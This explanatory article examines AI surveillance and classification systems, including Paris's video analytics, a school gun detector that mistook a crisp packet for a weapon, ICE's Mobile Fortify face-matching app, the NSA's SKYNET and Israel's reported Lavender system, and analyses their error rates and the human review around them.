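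La Quadrature du Net warns in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that renewals could make the surveillance almost permanent. It also points out that officials have interpreted the required level of risk broadly enough to cover Taylor Swift concerts. The 2026 law loosens the restrictions on which events can be covered and how long each authorisation lasts. The Constitutional Council relied partly on those restrictions when it approved the original experiment in 2023.

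An incident near the Château de Vincennes illustrates a reasonable case for everyday use of the software. A marten damaged fibre-optic cables there on three consecutive nights during the Games. Not yet knowing the cause, the police considered having the software report anyone who approached, but the law did not clearly allow it and the paperwork would have taken too long. Officers identified the marten by looking through the footage themselves. A temporary alert for movement beside a cable would have been easy to check and would not have involved judging anyone's character.

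Other requests went further. Some SNCF operators wanted the software to search for individuals automatically, and one RATP employee wanted it to identify illegal street vendors. Police officers in Paris suggested using it to alert them when a protest march suddenly changed direction. A march changing direction is still an event that a camera could probably detect, but identifying a vendor again means sorting people into kinds.

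### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

There is much less time to check a gun alert, and a mistake can do far more harm. Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland has used a gun detector made by Omnilert since 2023. It analyses footage from more than 7,000 cameras, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. If each camera gave one false alert a year, the district would get about 19 a day.

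On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The school's AI security software flagged the crisp packet as a possible gun. *High school’s AI security system confuses Doritos bag for a possible firearm* reports that he later said he had been holding the packet with two hands and one finger out.

Particle News, a news summary site, attributes the following timeline to district records. The alert came at 7:04 p.m., and the district's safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, unaware of this, reported the alert to the school's police officer. That officer called the local police, who arrived at about 7:23.

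By then the student had finished eating and put the packet in his pocket. He told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed guns at him, shouted at him to get on the ground, then handcuffed and searched him. They found only the packet. The safety staff had been able to rule out a gun from the picture, but the officers who came 17 minutes later could not, because he was no longer holding the packet.

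Omnilert said it regretted the incident and blamed the lighting, the packet's colouring and the way the student was holding it. The explanation about how he held it fits his own account, as well as the false alerts that people in Cannes caused by stretching out an arm. The company declined to release the image, so outsiders cannot judge how much the packet looked like a gun.

Omnilert and the district both maintained that the system had worked as designed, and the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, pointed out that it required human verification. Their account is fair to the software, which flagged a possible threat, and to the safety staff, who rejected it in two minutes, but it doesn't describe the whole arrangement well, because police still pointed guns at a boy the staff had already cleared.

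The district had someone to check the alert, but the police response did not depend on the result, because the principal could report an alert without first seeing that anyone had confirmed it. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* (2025) attributes the handcuffing to miscommunication among administrators, which is true but makes it sound like a one-off accident. If a response goes ahead unless someone hears that the alert was cancelled, any lost or unread message can send armed officers to an innocent person. Waiting for confirmation carries a different risk, since a lost message could delay help during a real shooting.

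The principal reported the alert 13 minutes after it appeared and 11 minutes after staff had cancelled it. One call to the safety staff would have added very little delay. A school might accept the first risk for the sake of speed, but that argument is weaker here because the principal did not call the police at once.

The district ordered annual retraining and clarified how principals and school police officers should pass on alerts after hours. Two members of the county council called for formal reviews. According to *AI alert system that mistook student's Doritos for a gun*, the software reported a possible weapon on 7 November at Parkville High School, also in the district. Police moved the students to a safe place, searched the building and found no threat. The principal told families that the police had ordered the search "out of an abundance of caution".

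## Matching faces on the street and acting on the result

Since May 2025, US immigration officers have used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that searches government databases for a matching face. A match can at best establish who someone is, but officers use it to help decide whether to arrest them. School safety staff in Baltimore County could rule out a gun by looking at the picture, but an officer can't check a name as easily, because he photographed the stranger to find out who the person was.

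Two agencies of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) use the app. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people inside the country, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) guards the borders. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* quotes a leaked email in which ICE told its deportation officers to use the app on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know". According to a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago, described in Democracy Now!'s *ICE Agents Film Minnesota Protesters & Immigrants* (2026), officers had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times by January 2026.

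### From a photograph to an arrest

The officer photographs someone's face with the phone. The app can also capture fingerprints without contact and photograph identity documents. It sends these to CBP, whose systems return "possible matches" with biographical details, according to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, a public list of the department's AI systems. CBP runs the matching software, which NEC supplies, and ICE's officers see only the results.

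Face-matching software turns each photograph into a list of numbers that describes the face. It compares the new list with those of the stored photographs, gives each pair a similarity score, and returns the people whose scores exceed a threshold. A badly chosen threshold or a poor picture can cause a matching error. People on a street turn away, wear caps or stand in bad light, and the stored picture may be ten years old.

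The officer then reads the record attached to the matched photograph. It can show the person's name and whether the government has ordered their removal from the country. *Mobile Fortify* (2026), a guide by the advocacy group Just Futures Law, says the record can also show information about family members, though it is unclear what this includes. The record may be wrong even if the match is right. For example, someone who arrived on a visa may since have become a citizen, but an old entry could still list her as a foreigner. Nathan Freed Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told Democracy Now! that some of the databases are "notoriously error-filled".

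Finally, the officer has to decide what to do. Before officers arrest someone on immigration grounds without a warrant, federal law requires them to assess whether the person is likely to escape before they could get one, which they can't determine from a photograph.

A search that finds nobody is also hard to interpret. During an operation in Florida, an ICE officer told a reporter that the app gets "a hit" if someone has been arrested before and the photograph is in a database. A citizen whose photograph the agencies have never held and an immigrant who crossed the border unseen would both produce no match, so the lack of a match doesn't show that someone is in the country illegally.

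### Searching 200 million photographs

The size of the database makes wrong matches more likely. Suppose that the software has a small probability *f* of wrongly matching a new photograph with a stored photograph of someone else, and that the database holds *N* photographs. If the person on the street is not in the database and the comparisons are independent, then

probability of at least one wrong match = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

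Mobile Fortify searches about 200 million images. The table uses invented values of *f* to show how small it has to be.

| Chance of wrongly matching one pair | Wrong matches expected per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 200 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 2 | 86% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.02 | 2% |

An error rate of one in a million would be excellent for unlocking a phone, which takes a single comparison, but useless here. Even at the error rate in the last row, if half of officers' first 100,000 searches with the app had been for people who were not in the database, about 1,000 of those people would have been matched to a stranger.

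The real comparisons are not independent, because relatives look alike and the database may hold several pictures of one person. Error rates can also differ between groups, and Wessler says the technology is wrong especially often about people with darker skin. Someone who is in the database will usually resemble their own photograph more than anyone else's, so the risk of a false match is greatest for people who are not in it. ICE's entry in the inventory gives neither a threshold nor an error rate, so an outsider cannot tell which row of the table is closest.

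### Two results for one woman in Oregon

The fullest public account of a mismatch comes from a lawsuit over immigration arrests in Oregon in late 2025. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes the opinion that Judge Mustafa Kasubhai issued on 27 February 2026. An officer photographed the lead plaintiff, whom the court calls M-J-M-A-, and the app returned a "similar person", but the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned somebody else. The judge observed that nothing short of fingerprinting would have provided certainty.

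This appears to be the incident in 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, which cites a CBP official's testimony that the app gave two different names for one woman, both wrong. The second search was useful because the conflicting names showed that at least one was wrong, which an officer could not have learned from the first search alone. Taking another photograph from a different angle is therefore an easy check, although both photographs can lead to the same wrong person.

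Officers had other uncertain information before anyone photographed her. They used an app called Elite, which maps people with an "immigration nexus". According to testimony, this could mean any earlier contact with the immigration authorities, even by someone who later became a citizen, and the leads were generally "not accurate". At an apartment complex that one officer called "target rich", they read out licence plates at random for a colleague to look up. In Woodburn, they followed a white van because its registered owner was on a target list, without confirming who was driving.

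One agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. A target like that gives officers a reason to accept a doubtful match, because a person they let go does not count towards it. Kasubhai granted a preliminary injunction, finding it likely that ICE had made unlawful arrests by failing to assess properly whether people would escape, which even a perfect face match does not show.

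### When a match outranks a birth certificate

404 Media reports that ICE has told lawmakers the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. That is hard to reconcile with the department's inventory, which calls the results "possible matches". If officers do as ICE described, having a person confirm the match loses its purpose, because they have to ignore the kind of evidence that could show it was wrong.

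A birth certificate alone may not be enough, because it carries no photograph and so doesn't prove that the person holding it is the one it names. But a face match may identify the person correctly and still link them to an outdated status. When the two conflict, it is sensible to look for better evidence, such as fingerprints taken with proper equipment. The digital rights group EFF (2025) cites at least one case in which ICE wrongly decided that a US citizen could be deported "based on biometric confirmation of his identity".

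According to Wessler, officers in Minnesota detained Mubashir Khalif Hussen, a 20-year-old US citizen, and refused to look at his passport card. They drove him to a federal building and insisted on scanning his face. They released him only after they had scanned it and he had persuaded them to look at the card, and they left him seven miles from where they had picked him up. Wessler represents Hussen in a class action against these stops, so this is one side's account. If it is accurate, the way officers used the app harmed Hussen even if the app made no mistake, since they could have settled the matter by reading his card at the start.

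DHS calls Mobile Fortify "a lawful law-enforcement tool" that supports "accurate identity and immigration-status verification". The department's statement, which appears in The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*, says that legal authorities and formal privacy oversight strictly limit how officers access, use and keep the data. It denies the newspaper's report that the app draws on social media or other public material. Officials also say that the app has sped up arrests and that officers now detain fewer people who have legal status.

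That last claim is plausible. An officer who doubts what someone tells him may take the person to an office for fingerprinting, while a correct match on the street could clear a lawful resident in a minute. To support the claim, DHS would have to publish how often officers detained people with legal status before and after the app arrived. It would also have to publish the number of stops, because a faster check may lead officers to stop more people. The total number of wrongful detentions could then rise even if a smaller share of stops ended in one.

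### Safeguards after deployment

DHS classed the app as "high-impact", meaning its output can be a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. In the inventory DHS published in January 2026, eight months after officers started using the app, ICE listed six safeguards as still in progress: testing before deployment, the impact assessment, independent review, operator training, a fail-safe and an appeal process. ICE also said it had not trained, tested or evaluated the matching models, and referred readers to CBP.

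The Week's *ICE’s facial scanning is the tip of the surveillance iceberg* reports that CBP claimed to have "sufficient monitoring protocols" while ICE was still developing its own. CBP may know how well the software matches faces at a border desk, where travellers stand still in good light, but ICE would still have to test how well it works when an officer photographs someone through a car window.

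The White House budget office told agencies to bring high-impact systems up to its minimum standards by 3 April 2026 or safely stop using them. DHS did not update its AI inventory until July. The update generally filled in the missing sections, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what happened between April and July with systems that had previously listed none of the required safeguards. In the same update, ICE moved a tool for capturing licence plates back to "pilot" status and deleted its answers about the tool's safeguards. Pilots are exempt from the minimum standards if they are limited in scale and duration.

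An early review of ICE's Mobile Fortify app found that it required a full privacy impact assessment, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025). ICE nevertheless concluded that no new assessment was needed. Several Democratic senators have asked ICE to stop using the app, and members of Congress have introduced bills that would ban ICE and CBP from using face recognition or sharply limit its use away from ports of entry.

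### An app for local police

ICE also plans to give local police a related app. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported in June that it could go to more than a thousand agencies in a programme under which ICE authorises local officers to do some immigration work. Two weeks later, the headline of Anderson (2026) was *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*.

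Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* describes a plan set out in a privacy document that ICE approved in September 2025. An officer photographs a face, and the app compares it with more than 250 million records. The app then sends the officer a text message with either an instruction not to detain the person for ICE or a reference code for requesting more information from ICE.

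The local officer therefore sees much less than an ICE officer does. This protects the privacy of whoever is in the record, and a call to ICE could bring a second person into the decision. But an officer who receives only a code cannot notice, for example, that the record describes someone twenty years older than the person they stopped. Whether the call catches such a mistake depends on whether the ICE employee who answers compares the two faces or just reads out the record.

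Local police would also use the app on a different population from the one scanned in targeted operations. Suppose, using invented figures, that the app detects 95% of removable people (those the government may deport) and wrongly links 2% of everyone else to a removable person's record. If half the people scanned in targeted operations are removable, 10,000 scans would produce 4,750 correct codes and 100 wrong ones. If only 1% of the people scanned on ordinary patrols are removable, the same number of scans would produce 95 correct codes and 198 wrong ones, so about two-thirds would be wrong. Good results in targeted operations would therefore be poor evidence for using the app at traffic stops.

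According to ICE's document, officers will not know a person's citizenship when they take the photograph, and some of those photographed will be US citizens. The app gives people no notice when they are photographed. CBP keeps every new photograph and the location where the officer took it for 15 years, even if the photograph matches nobody. The document doesn't settle how someone could challenge a wrong match, and people who never learn they were scanned have no reason to try.

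### Two people to confirm a match

European law restricts both when police may search for faces and what they may do with a match. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans police from using live remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that compare every passer-by with a watch list, in public places. Member states may allow exceptions to search for particular missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police may start before getting approval but must apply for it within 24 hours.

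This ban has applied since February 2025, but it would probably not cover an officer who stops someone and photographs their face. An explanatory note in the Act preserves the power of police and immigration authorities to check the identity of a person who is present. The authorities may search databases without prior approval if the person refuses to be identified or cannot prove who they are, though Hussen's lawyer says he was offering proof of his identity.

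Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on a match from a remote identification system until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If legislators consider this requirement disproportionate, national or EU law can waive it for policing, migration and border control, where a mistake can lead to an arrest. The rule is due to apply from December 2027.

If ICE had followed such a rule in Oregon, the officer's doubt about the "similar person" should have been enough to stop the match from counting. Two confirmations are worth less when both people compare the same blurred photograph with the same candidate. It would be better for one to compare the faces and the other to check a document or fingerprints. Neither would check whether the person's immigration record was up to date, because the rule covers only the identification.

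### Observers called domestic terrorists

In Maine in January 2026, an immigration agent photographed the licence plate of Colleen Fagan, a social worker who was recording him. When she asked why, he told her that "we have a nice little database" and that she was now considered a domestic terrorist. Fagan and another observer, Elinor Hilton, sued in February. Their complaint, Protect Democracy's *Hilton v Noem ECF 1 Complaint* (2026), alleges that an agent told Hilton that if she kept "coming to things like this" she would go on a domestic terrorist watch list, and that agents would then come to her house that night.

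Taken literally, the agents' words contain most of a rule for labelling someone a threat. The category is "domestic terrorist", the proxy is watching and recording officers, the threshold is doing so repeatedly, and the action is a visit to the person's home. The proxy has almost nothing to do with the category, because federal law defines domestic terrorism as criminal acts dangerous to human life that appear intended to intimidate civilians or to coerce or influence a government. Filming an arrest from the pavement does not endanger anyone's life, and Wessler says the First Amendment protects it.

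Any such rule may have existed only in the agents' remarks. OPB's *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (2026) reports that Todd Lyons, ICE's acting director, told Congress there was "no database that's tracking United States citizens". The department's lawyers later told the court that neither woman's name had gone into a database, although the photographs still existed. They pointed to a 2019 policy against targeting people for exercising their First Amendment rights, and one of them said, "We don't think what happened here was proper." The plaintiffs argue that if the denials are true, the agents lied about a terrorist watch list to frighten people.

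Lyons's assurance can be accurate only if "tracking" has a narrow meaning. According to ICE's document on the app for local police, which its privacy office had approved months earlier, CBP will keep photographs of US citizens for 15 years. A government can store a citizen's photograph with the date and place without calling the collection a database of protesters.

The evidence that officers use Mobile Fortify itself on observers is weaker. Hilton and Fagan allege that agents scanned their faces. Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues* says legal observers in Minnesota and Illinois reported that agents photographed them and their vehicles. But a photograph alone doesn't show that anyone ran a search, and Wessler said in January that the ACLU did not know how much agents were using face recognition on protesters and observers. The app's logs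 would show whether officers had searched for these people.

Judge John Woodcock denied the two women an emergency order. He considered their request too broad and probably unenforceable, but wrote that the case raised serious constitutional issues, which he preferred to resolve at a normal pace. In April the plaintiffs added a claim about what may happen after agents collect an observer's details. Protect Democracy's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) states that agents recorded the licence plate of a car Polyxenia Pantos was driving while she observed them on 20 January. Border officers later detained Pantos as she returned from Canada and put her through enhanced screening.

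The sequence suggests a connection, but the car belonged to Pantos's spouse, Carlyn Williams, so the plate alone would have led to Williams. Agents may have collected more than the plate or linked the couple through other records, or the border officers may have had an unrelated reason for stopping Pantos. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, reports that court records in the case show how CBP's screening can draw on ICE's data about a person, which makes a connection possible. To establish one, the court would need the entry that led the border officers to stop Pantos and the name of whoever created it.

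## Scoring a population for membership of an armed group

Mobile Fortify returns a result only for someone an officer has chosen to photograph. Intelligence agencies have also tried scoring almost everyone in a population on how closely they resemble known members of an armed group. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, scored mobile phone users in Pakistan in a project called SKYNET. Israeli intelligence officers say their army scored the people of Gaza using a system called Lavender.

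Engineers gave both systems data about people they already counted as members, and the software searched for others like them, so neither system needed a written definition of a member. Any mistake in choosing the examples therefore carried over into the criteria the software used.

### Learning what a courier is from seven phones

Al-Qaeda's leaders relied on couriers, and the CIA used phone records to track one of them to Osama bin Laden's hiding place. To find more couriers, NSA analysts asked whether the phones of a handful of known ones could lead them to other phones that "behave similarly". Their question appears in slides from June 2012, which Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces.

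They used metadata, which shows which phones were in contact, when and where, but not what anyone said. They looked at every phone seen in Pakistan that had not been outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, which gave them about 55 million "selectors", or identifiers such as phone numbers. One person can have several, so this was not a count of people.

The analysts used these records to calculate 80 features of each phone's movements and communications. Another NSA presentation, which The Intercept also published as *SKYNET* (2015), lists behaviour they thought worth searching for, including trips between Peshawar and Lahore, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, switching the phone off often, and using it only for incoming calls. A trader with customers in both cities would make the same trips, and someone short of credit may use the phone only for incoming calls.

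The analysts had only seven examples of couriers, each a phone number paired with a SIM card. They began by averaging the features of these seven and scoring every other phone by how close it came to the average. When the threshold was low enough to find half of the couriers, this method also flagged 20% of ordinary phones, which would be 11 million across the country.

They did much better with a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts phones with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone connected to more than 60 masts in a month and, if so, whether its owner changed the SIM card more than twice. Each path ends in a label, "courier" or "not courier", whichever fits most of the training examples that reached it. The software chooses questions that separate the examples well, but builds each tree from a different random selection of phones and features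 so that the trees don't all make the same mistakes. A phone's score is the share of trees that label it "courier".

In SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the random forest a good algorithm. But he objected that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative, and that the agency had not tested the results adequately. With only seven couriers to learn from, the forest could easily learn a trait they shared by chance. Adding more trees would not correct this, because they would all learn from the same examples.

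The analysts tested the forest by leaving out one courier pair at a time, training the forest on the other six pairs and 100,000 random Pakistani phones, and checking whether it recognised the pair left out. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to couriers, which was reasonable because couriers are so rare. But the slides don't state how many people used the seven pairs. If one courier had used two of them, the forest could have recognised his second phone from his first, which is easier than finding a courier who wasn't in the training data.

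### What the error rates mean for 55 million phones

The forest wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones when the analysts set the threshold to miss half of the couriers. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that, at that rate, it would wrongly flag about 99,000 of 55 million phones.

The analysts then searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" to find more training examples, took the mobile numbers in those reports, and kept the ones with "interesting" travel patterns. With these added, the false positive rate fell to 0.008%, or about 4,400 phones nationwide.

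Some of this improvement may be circular. A number in a report about couriers might belong to a courier, his landlord or a wrong suspect. By keeping only the numbers with interesting travel patterns, the analysts also made the forest more likely to select for those patterns, whether or not they distinguish couriers from other travellers.

Nobody knew how many courier phones there were, so the share of correct labels is unknown. The table uses three invented totals. In each case, the forest finds half of the courier phones.

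| Courier phones in the country | Courier phones found | Share of flagged phones that are couriers', at 0.18% | Share at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

Even the middle row would be impressive to an analyst choosing which phones to monitor, because a list on which 10% of the phones belong to couriers is over 5,000 times better than picking phones at random. But if someone used the same list to choose whom to kill, nine out of ten of the people chosen would not be couriers.

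The lower error rate is also uncertain. In a test on 100,000 phones, 0.008% is only eight phones, so chance alone could put the true national figure anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. The miss rate is even less certain because it comes from seven pairs.

The analysts had another reason to think they were "on the right track". The NSA was already monitoring 21 of the 500 phones with the highest scores, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. This is evidence that the random forest could pick out phones of interest to the NSA, but not necessarily those of couriers. The Intercept (2015) reports that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's own spy agency and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The scores couldn't show whether each of the other 479 phones was a new discovery or a mistake.

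### Why a journalist came top

The slides single out the phone that scored highest among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. It probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide about him includes his photograph and a terrorist watch-list number, and describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group.

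His job is enough to explain the score. He had interviewed bin Laden several times, received his taped messages, and spent his career reporting on al-Qaeda and the Taliban. A reporter who does this has to visit the same cities as a courier and talk to the same people. The features included his journeys and calls, but not the television reporting that followed.

The negative examples would not have helped much either. The analysts used 100,000 random phones, or about one in 550. If 50 journalists in Pakistan had worked as Zaidan did, the sample would probably have included none of them, so the forest would have had no example of a harmless person who moved like a courier.

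The accusation does not seem to have originated with SKYNET. The Intercept points out that his watch-list number suggests the government already had a file on him. The analysts may have thought the existing label confirmed the score, but both could have come from the same fact, that he met al-Qaeda's leaders. If so, they were not independent evidence, just as three warnings ignored by a deaf man are not three separate reasons to suspect him. The presentation gives no evidence for the label, and the NSA declined to explain it.

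The analysts also listed his employer on their slide. His job was the most obvious innocent explanation, but they still used him to demonstrate what the system could do.

A high score could still have been correct as a sign that Zaidan was worth watching, even if it did not show that he was a member. Following him might have led to bin Laden, who worried about this and wrote in 2010 that somebody could hide a tracking chip in a journalist's belongings. Zaidan also objected to the surveillance, telling The Intercept that monitoring journalists was "absolutely immoral and unethical".

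### Whether anyone died because of a SKYNET score

No published evidence shows that the United States killed anyone because of a SKYNET score alone. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was not talking about this program. The 99,000 false positives are an estimate of wrongly flagged phones, not deaths.

*How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, published by Just Security, considers it much more likely that analysts used such results as one of several sources of intelligence. It credits Martin Robbins of The Guardian with questioning whether and how the information was used in targeting decisions. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that he expected the algorithm to be advisory, with people making the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so". The second NSA presentation partly supports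 this, because it has a "human in the loop" who evaluates the travel reports and decides which deserve attention, but it doesn't mention strikes. Popular Science notes that the slides are old and that the NSA may since have improved or abandoned the method.

An advisory score can still contribute to a wrongful killing. If an officer believes an informant's doubtful report because the score is high, the score has affected the decision even though nobody acted on it alone. Just Security also cites records in which US officials classified the great majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown". In those cases, officials did not learn from the strike whether the intelligence had been right.

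### How Lavender reportedly rated the people of Gaza

Much less of the evidence about Lavender is public. Abraham (2024) reported on the system in April 2024 for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister publication, Local Call, using the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, summarises the method they described. The army gathered information on nearly all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents through mass surveillance. Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of the armed groups Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. It rated each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a member. Someone with several incriminating features got a high rating and became a potential target.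 GZERO Media's *Israel's Lavender* lists location data, social media profiles and phone information among the inputs.

At one point the list of suspects contained about 37,000 people, or one in 62 residents. The officers described it as a list of men, so the proportion of adult men listed must have been considerably higher. Lowering the cut-off for the rating would add people who resemble the known members less, so an error rate measured at one cut-off cannot be applied to a lower one.

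The choice of training examples may have mattered even more. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had used data on employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Fortune reports that the training data included civil-defence workers, who rescue people and put out fires. Hamas ran Gaza's government, so these workers could have had regular contact with Hamas officials without taking part in any fighting. If the engineers labelled them as members, Lavender would have learned to treat signs of working for the government as evidence of belonging to an armed group.

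### What a 10% error rate would mean

According to the officers, the army checked a sample of Lavender's results, found that about 90% were correct, and then approved its widespread use. If 10% of the whole list was wrong, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The number of them that the army attacked is unknown. Democracy Now! describes another system, "Where's Daddy?", that tracked people on the list so that the army could attack them at home with their families. A mistake in the list could therefore also have led to the deaths of relatives and neighbours.

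The 90% is a positive predictive value, so it does not measure how many members Lavender missed, but it allows a rough comparison with SKYNET. If the list included 3,700 of the nearly 2.27 million residents who were not members, the false positive rate was about 0.16%, almost the same as the 0.18% in the NSA's test. But about 90% of Lavender's labels would have been right, compared with perhaps 0.5% of SKYNET's. The difference comes almost entirely from the base rate, since the same figures imply at least 33,000 members in a small territory, while couriers were a tiny group in a large country.

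Checking only a sample also leaves the error rate uncertain. If the army had checked 300 names and found 30 wrong, for example, the true error rate could plausibly be about 7% to 14%, which would mean between 2,500 and 5,200 people.

A larger uncertainty is what the checkers counted as an error. If they counted anyone on the payroll of Hamas's government as a member, they would have marked a civil-defence worker as a correct result. Under a narrower definition, the same list would have had a higher error rate. The checkers presumably also relied on the army's intelligence, which may have contained the same mistakes as the data that Lavender used. Even a correct finding of membership does not settle whether the law of war allows an attack.

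One of the officers defended using Lavender for low-ranking targets, saying there was no time in a war to examine each one carefully. He said the army was willing to accept the machine's margin of error rather than use people and time on a junior militant. His argument would be stronger if the army had compared Lavender with analysts working without it, who also make mistakes. But saving time also means checking less carefully whether the target is a militant at all, which puts wrongly marked people at risk.

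### The army's denial

The army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers could attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own rules.

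The table separates the main claims by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The army has a tool that combines intelligence about suspected operatives | The army's own statement |
| A senior intelligence officer argued for a machine that generates targets | His published book |
| Residents received a rating from 1 to 100, and about 37,000 people were marked | Unnamed officers; the army denies using a system that identifies operatives |
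| About 10% of the marked people in a sample were wrong | Unnamed officers |
| Training data included people who were not militants | Unnamed source or sources |
| Reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target | Unnamed officers; the army says its rules require an independent check |

The book, *The Human-Machine Team* (2021), was published under the name "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom Abraham identified as the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. According to Abraham, the general proposed a machine that could process enormous amounts of data and produce thousands of potential targets in a war. He complained of a human bottleneck both in finding targets and in approving them. The officers' account of Lavender is more plausible because a man in a position to build such a system had publicly argued for faster approvals, though this does not prove that Lavender worked as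 they said.

Some of the disagreement may be about words, since an army can describe a rating in its database as information rather than a prediction. The army's denial and the officers' account conflict most clearly on whether analysts checked the targets independently. Even there, the army may have had the rule it described while officers under pressure ignored it. Records of how long each review took and how many names the reviewers rejected would do much to settle the question.

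In 2026 Haaretz reported, citing internal army documents, that the army had installed a system called Server in the Sky on its Hermes drones. The system detects and classifies targets using the drone's own sensors and determines whether to pass the information to commanders, aircrew or ground troops. The documents also describe a set of ten cameras that can watch up to 80 square kilometres from one aircraft and store the images, so that analysts can later reconstruct what happened. Although classifying sensor data is a different task from rating residents by their records, an archive like this could show where people had been and whom they had met, even if they carried no phone. SKYNET took that kind of information from call records.

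### What a reviewer can check in 20 seconds

Early in the war, officers had sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists and did not have to examine the underlying intelligence or why Lavender had listed someone. In the passage quoted by Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure he was male.

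At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Spending an hour on each name would take 20 people most of a year. A large army could probably find 20 people, so it could have reviewed the names more carefully and still used the list, although this would have slowed the strikes.

The length of the review matters less than what the reviewer can find out. Checking a target's sex catches a mistake only if Lavender has marked a woman. If all 3,700 wrongly marked people were men, the reviewers could have done this check perfectly and still left all of them on the list.

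Reviewing the same data for longer might not help much. Suppose Lavender gives a man a high rating because his phone has often been near the phones of Hamas members. The reviewer opens the man's file, sees the same meetings and finds them suspicious. This confirms only that the data contain the pattern. The reviewer still doesn't know whether the man met the Hamas members as a fighter or to repair their water pipes, and has no ground truth to check the label against.

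Suppose instead that the reviewer has evidence Lavender did not use, such as a recent report from someone who knows the man. If this evidence exposed 80% of the mistakes and did not lead the reviewer to reject any correct names, 740 of the 3,700 wrong names would remain. By the army's account, its directives call for this kind of check, but that does not show whether reviewers had the evidence to carry it out.

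Their rejections would also help improve the software if they were kept. According to an after-action report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, the Gospel, another Israeli system that recommends targets, had data on what was a target but lacked data on what wasn't, because analysts had discarded the intelligence that they decided did not show a target. A system trained this way has few examples of suspicion that turned out to be unjustified, which it would need to recognise someone like Zaidan.

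### An experiment on following a machine's advice

Reviewers may also accept a label when they have good reason to doubt it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, changed their minds in a military task.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some or all of the aircraft's distinguishing features hidden. They gave an answer, then usually received a recommendation, which they could follow or ignore. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still being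 tested and trained.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. That may understate how often they deferred to the advice, because they had no reason to change when it agreed with them. If the advice was right half the time, as the design suggests, it would have contradicted about half of their answers. If they changed only when contradicted, they deferred in nearly half of those cases.

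Horowitz and Kahn also scored participants on their knowledge of AI, their familiarity with it and their experience of using it. Participants with the lowest scores changed their answers 20% of the time after advice from an algorithm. The rate rose to 25% for those with moderate scores, then fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know enough to trust AI but not enough to see its limits. If they are right, a short introductory course on a targeting system could make officers more likely to defer to it.

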